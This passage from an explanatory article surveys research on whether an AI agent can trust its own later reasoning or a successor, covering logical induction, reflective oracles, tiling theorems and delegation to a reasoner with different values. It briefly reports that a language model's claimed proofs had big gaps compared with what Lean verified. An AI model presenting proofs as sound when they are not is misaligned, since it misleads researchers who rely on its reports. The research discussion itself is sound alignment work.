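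Their stronger argument is that the procrastination paradox requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, with or without formal proof. An early probabilistic system supports this. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky announced in 2013 Christiano's new approach to the "Löb Problem". Christiano's system assigns probabilities to claims instead of proving them, and it can describe its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small margin of error. But Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent using it can put off pressing the button forever, in almost the same way as an agent that uses proofs.

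A single system that lets an agent trust itself almost completely is weak evidence about agents with more modest trust. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but an agent can still be 99% confident in its reasoning because that reasoning has worked well so far. The procrastination paradox seems harder to escape, because an agent with any kind of reasoning can mistakenly rely on a successor to act when that successor is only relying on the next one.

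One reader of Payor's post suggested accepting a small chance of failure in each generation, as long as the total stayed small. If the first successor had at most a 1% chance of refusing the chocolate, and this limit halved with each generation, the total would stay below 2% however long the chain became. Payor agreed that high probability may be the right standard in realistic settings, but asked what reason the agent would have to trust the probabilities.

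## Self-trust in agents that reason with probabilities

High probability is an easier standard than proof, partly because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. For example, a chess program can be almost certain that "if I ever become 95% sure that a pawn may legally move backwards, then it may", because it expects never to become that sure. It can still give almost no chance to the claim that a pawn may move backwards. But if a program that reasons only by proof could prove "if I can prove that a pawn may legally move backwards, then it may", it could also prove that the move is legal. Demski and colleagues credit the observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that an agent reasoning with probabilities would keep its own design.

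An agent that reasons with probabilities can approve a successor without ruling out mistakes. If the successor acts only on claims it is at least 95% sure of, and the agent expects at least 95% of those claims to be true, the agent should expect at most 50 mistakes in a thousand actions. But to have a reason to expect that many of the claims to be true, the agent must be able to hold beliefs about a reasoner like itself, which is surprisingly hard in ordinary probability theory.

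### Beliefs about an agent like oneself

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. It can count on learning the truth only if the truth is on the list. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and its list contains every environment that a computer program could produce. But no computer program can do what AIXI does, so an environment that contains another AIXI is missing from the list. Lengthening the list doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that uses the longer list is more complex too.

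In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this with *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Given a program and a number such as 50%, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above that number. The program may itself consult the oracle, which can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 50%, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering yes at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

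Programs that can consult such an oracle can reason about other programs that consult it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this to construct agents that each start by assigning nonzero probability to the others' actual behavior, and so can learn to predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a predictor's hypotheses can also include universes containing agents that use that same predictor.

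But these agents can foresee too much. At 10:00, a chess program with a reflective oracle could look up the move it will play at 10:01 and play it at once. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can look up everything the successor will do, but that doesn't explain how an agent could trust a better player whose moves it can't predict, which was the original problem. Nobody could build a reflective oracle either. At best, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but it can never confirm that they have settled.

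### A market in unproved claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that has no such foresight and that an ordinary computer could in principle run. The paper treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 50% on some day, anyone can buy or sell its share that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares to a theorem prover, publishes one proved claim after another.

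The traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices. The time each takes to compute its orders must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the claims are "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for digits too far along to compute quickly. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share in each claim. About one in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain about 2 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 12 cents, the trader could profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, long before the reasoner can compute the digits.

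The traders exist only inside the algorithm. Each day the algorithm pools a growing list of traders, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which the pool could gain at most a tiny amount that day, however the open claims turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. The claims can be about programs as well as numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests pricing the claim that another program will cooperate, so that an agent can have a useful opinion before anyone finds a proof.

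A logical inductor also learns to trust proofs. Suppose the published theorems come from a standard system of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor becomes nearly certain that the system has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length grows very fast from day to day. Its probability that the system has no proof of a contradiction of any length never approaches 0 or 1.

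The limited claim may be enough for a chess program. If its successor found a proof that an illegal move was legal, that proof and the short calculation showing the move is illegal would together form a contradiction not much longer than the proof itself. The program is nearly certain that no contradiction that short exists.

### What the reasoner expects to believe later

An agent deciding whether to think longer also needs beliefs about its own later probabilities. Because a computation sets the prices, the market can include claims about future prices.

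Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the inductor gives to claim φ on day n, and Eₙ(X) its estimate of a quantity X on that day. Let m be a later day, such as day 2n, and let φₙ be the nth in a series of claims that a program can generate quickly. The first result is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

where ≈ means that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, the inductor's present probability is already the average of what it expects to think later. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "no expected net update".

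A trader could profit if the rule kept failing. Suppose the inductor gives a claim 50% today but expects to give it 60% later. The trader buys a share for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a promise to pay the share's price on that later day. When the day comes, it sells the share and hands over the proceeds, keeping a profit of 10 cents whatever the price is.

Skyrms had to assume a form of self-trust, condition M, to show that a minute of pure thought is worth having. For a logical inductor, similar self-trust follows from how it forms its beliefs, at least in the long run.

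The *self-trust theorem* is about cases in which the later self is confident. Roughly, it is

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above p, then under that supposition it gives the claim at least p now. This is close to total trust, the condition under which an agent does at least as well by leaving any decision to its later self. The exact statement is

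Eₙ(1(φₙ) × C) ≳ p × Eₙ(C)

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. C is 0 if the later probability is p or less, rises in a straight line to 1 just above p, and stays at 1 for higher probabilities. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Return to plan A, worth 60, and plan B, worth 100 or 0. Suppose the agent gives a 30% chance to its analysis leaving it more than 90% sure that plan B works. Ignoring the narrow slope, Eₙ(C) is 0.3, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent must therefore give at least a 27% chance to becoming confident and being right, which leaves at most 3% for becoming confident and being wrong. If its later self takes plan B only when it is that confident, thinking first is worth at least

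0.27 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 69

before the cost of the analysis, compared with 60 for acting now.

C has a slope because some claims refer to themselves, like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "my later probability for this claim will be below 50%". If that probability turns out to be 50% or more, φ is false, so the agent would be wrong to trust a later self that was 50% sure of it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such claims to a friend with a brain scanner asking whether you will give this very claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Growing confident that you will makes the claim false, and growing doubtful makes it true. A logical inductor's probability for such a claim settles so close to the threshold that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on. C is nearly zero there, so the theorem requires almost no trust.

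### What the guarantee leaves out

The shortfall in the theorem can matter a great deal on any particular day. If it is 0.1 in the example, the agent can rely on only a 17% chance of becoming confident and being right. Thinking first is then guaranteed to be worth at least 17 + 42 = 59, which is less than acting now is worth. The shortfall eventually vanishes, but the agent has no useful estimate of when. The theorem is also about long series of claims, while plan B may be a one-time decision. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

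The theorem applies better to further thinking than to self-modification, because it describes a reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. After a rewrite, the later probabilities may come from a different program, and traders that could not exploit the original might be able to exploit the new one.

This kind of self-trust also doesn't cover values. A stamp collector that came to want only coins could still have perfectly trustworthy beliefs about stamps. A logical inductor has no goal of its own, and it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about next.

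### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

We can get part of the way to choices by attaching a simple rule to a logical inductor. Suppose the later self will take whichever of two plans it then expects to be worth more. Let w_A be 1 if it takes plan A and 0 if not, and define w_B in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the rule of no expected net update still holds when the later prices determine which quantities count. This gives the following argument:

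1. The agent's present estimate of what its later self will get is E_now(w_A × A + w_B × B).
2. By the rule, this is approximately E_now(w_A × E_later(A) + w_B × E_later(B)).
3. The later self takes the plan it values more, so this is the present estimate of whichever is larger, E_later(A) or E_later(B).
4. That is at least as high as the present estimate of either plan.

(Strictly, the later self has to shift gradually from one plan to the other as their values cross, but this loses very little.)

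An agent with a logical inductor's beliefs should eventually expect to gain from further thinking if the thinking itself doesn't reduce its payoff, much as in Good's theorem. The argument and the theorem both require that the agent's later self have the same utility function as its present self, and that payoffs not depend on how the agent decides.

Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for agents that choose using logical induction, and Demski hopes to improve on it significantly. Demski and colleagues have also sketched tiling theorems for updateless agents with ordinary probabilities. In the first theorem, the agent picks its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes a self-rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one, as in the example of the robot that only pretends to solder. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies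 are worth the same, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself. This proves little about self-trust, because an agent that has already picked all its future actions has no later decisions it would need to trust itself to make.

Their main theorem has the agent choose one action at a time, which can leave its own choices badly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, and then do so again with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80% sure that it presses red the other time, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It presses red both times, and it would have gained from a rewrite that made it press green. The theorem excludes cases like this by assuming that:

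- a rewrite changes only one later choice and can't force further rewrites;
- a rewrite is worth exactly as much as acting the same way now and making the changed choice later without one;
- the agent is certain that its later self will use the same rule for choosing, although it needn't know what the rule will select;
- it is certain that the action its later self selects will also fit best with the best present action;
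- it values "whatever later action turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best action it could specify now.

Under these assumptions, a rewrite can give the agent at most the value of the best pair of actions, one now and one later. The agent expects at least that much if it takes the best present action and lets its later self work out the later one, so it never strictly prefers a rewrite.

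The theorem mostly respects Vinge's principle, because the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do. But Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption nearly violates the principle. Suppose the best of thirty chess moves wins 75% of the time and takes a minute to find. Before that minute, the player must value its coming choice at 75% or more, without knowing which move it will be.

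A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that updateless agents probably would not keep their design, because an early agent deciding what to build faces a different decision from the one its successor will face. The theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because its second assumption is that the two decisions are equivalent.

Logical induction could make the assumptions about self-knowledge more realistic, but it fits badly with updateless choice. A logical inductor's early beliefs are poor. It also prices only finitely many claims on any day, and these don't include a claim listing all of tomorrow's prices, which would be far longer than any claim it does price. In unpublished work, Eisenstat adds rules for these long claims, so that a day of thinking amounts to observing the new prices and updating on them in the ordinary way. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and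 a few further rules would be enough for a better tiling theorem.

In *Coherent Care*, an essay written in preparation for the next theorem, Demski argues that it is unfair to judge a way of deciding by a problem the agent has wrong beliefs about. Demski therefore proposes requiring *calibration*, which means that when the agent decides, its probabilities match what happens to agents that decide as it does. Demski accepts that real agents can be deeply mistaken and that Bayesian updating doesn't always correct them, so guarantees about what an agent learns should eventually replace this condition.

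### Predicting one's later actions instead of planning them

AIXI trusts itself by default, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If it reasoned like AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones from experience can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them.

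This agent may also distrust itself when it shouldn't. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 50, arriving 100 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability s, the expected value of jumping in is 100 × s, so it jumps only if s is above 0.5. If s is 0.3, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole trip would jump in and swim.

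Complete self-knowledge solves the problem. Suppose the agent correctly predicts what it would do in every situation, including those it never enters, and always takes the best current action given those predictions. Then changing its action in any single situation can't improve its policy. When rewards are discounted, a policy that no such change can improve is as good as an ideal plan.

An earlier design called Self-AIXI was supposed to approach this result by learning about itself. The argument for it required the agent's own policy to be among the hypotheses it considered, but included no example where this held. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives examples using reflective oracles. The argument also required the agent to have reasonable beliefs about actions it doesn't take, which according to Wyeth essentially assumes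 the conclusion.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will do almost as well as an ideal planner if it is nearly certain of both the true environment and its own true policy. The proposed theorem requires the agent to give the two together a probability of at least 1 − δ, for a small enough δ. Wyeth later found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a special kind of reflective oracle might repair it.

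The island example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent's actual policy is to stay, although it would swim if it were ever in the water. It assigns 99% probability to following this policy and 1% to being an erratic agent that jumps in half the time and then drowns. To value jumping, it supposes that it jumps. Since its actual policy never jumps, it concludes that it must be the erratic agent and values jumping at 0. It therefore stays on the island, which is consistent with the policy it was 99% sure it followed.

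A self-trust assumption can therefore make such an agent as good as an ideal planner, but the assumption has to cover choices the agent never makes as well as its usual behaviour.

### When one reasoner should trust another

Demski's current programme applies the same ideas to two separate reasoners. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for applicants to a research training programme, describes one logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress and another representing progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. Another version of the MATS profile begins with the simpler case of an agent that has to trust itself. For now, Demski has given less priority to updateless choice and studies reasoners that act on their current beliefs.

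The standard is the total trust of Dorst and colleagues, who assumed that the expert shares the agent's values. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They assumed that the expert is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the decisions the agent faces vary widely enough. Under these assumptions, the agent can safely leave all of those decisions to the expert only if the expert shares every preference between acts that the agent would have after learning exactly what the expert believes and values.

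This is close to perfect alignment, but the agent can accept less if it delegates only some decisions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person who is 50% sure of rain will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. An adviser will be either 60% or 40% sure of rain, but is so underconfident that it always rains in the first case and never in the second.

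If the price is 0.55, the person alone would decline. The adviser buys only when it is going to rain, so delegating gives the person an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. If the price is 0.9, the adviser declines even when it is going to rain, but the person alone would also decline. The person therefore never does worse by delegating, although they would disagree with the adviser's refusal if they learned that the adviser was 60% sure of rain.

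A successor with greater abilities also meets decisions that the present agent would never have faced. Suppose an agent gets 60 from each decision it makes itself. A successor with slightly different values gets 80 for it on ordinary decisions, but occasionally finds a new option that the successor likes and the agent values at −500. If this happens 2% of the time, delegating is worth

0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 500 = 68.4

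If it happens 5% of the time, delegating is worth only 51. The successor's values are the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to delegate just by measuring how far they differ from its own. It also needs to know which decisions the successor will face.

In mid-2026, Demski reported in *What Comes with Cheap Math* on an attempt to carry the theorems about deference over to logical inductors. Demski and Anson Berns used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 for most of the work and had it check the proofs with the proof checker Lean. They arrived at a criterion for when one inductor is trustworthy by another's standards and applied it to proposed designs, with Demski concentrating on positive results and Berns on negative ones. Several times they found big gaps between the model's claimed proofs and what Lean had verified. Demski was still working through the results by hand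 and expected to find more gaps.

Demski lists several ways in which the model falls short of reality, even if all the proofs are right. Its agents would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as when a successor's prediction that a project will fail causes investors to withdraw and the project to fail. It also covers what people should train an AI to aim at, but not whether the training would succeed.

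### Which conditions an agent could check

The results differ in what they need from the later reasoner, and in how much of it the present agent could find out:

| Result | Condition on the later reasoner | Could the agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trust theorem | Runs the same logical inductor for long enough | It can read the code, but can't tell how long is enough |
| Gain from leaving a choice to later | Also has the same utility function and takes the best plan | Yes, if the code states both clearly |
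| Tiling for updateless agents | Uses the same rule, fits its choices together and is as good as the agent expects | Only the rule |
| Matching an ideal planner | Acts as predicted even in situations the agent avoids | Not from its ordinary record |
| Leaving every decision to another reasoner | Has total trust and almost the same values | No, because the decisions are too varied to test |
| Leaving some decisions to another reasoner | Does well on average at the decisions it will meet | Yes, if it has a record on similar decisions |

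Some of these checks also concern the rest of the world. An agent can read its successor's utility function, but it can't learn from this whether a predictor is reading the same code and will make the payoffs depend on how the successor decides.

If the ordinary record doesn't cover a situation, the agent may be able to create a better one easily. On the island, it could first swim in water shallow enough to stand in. That would show whether it chooses to swim once it is in the water, but it would still have to judge whether it would make the same choice in water too deep to stand in.
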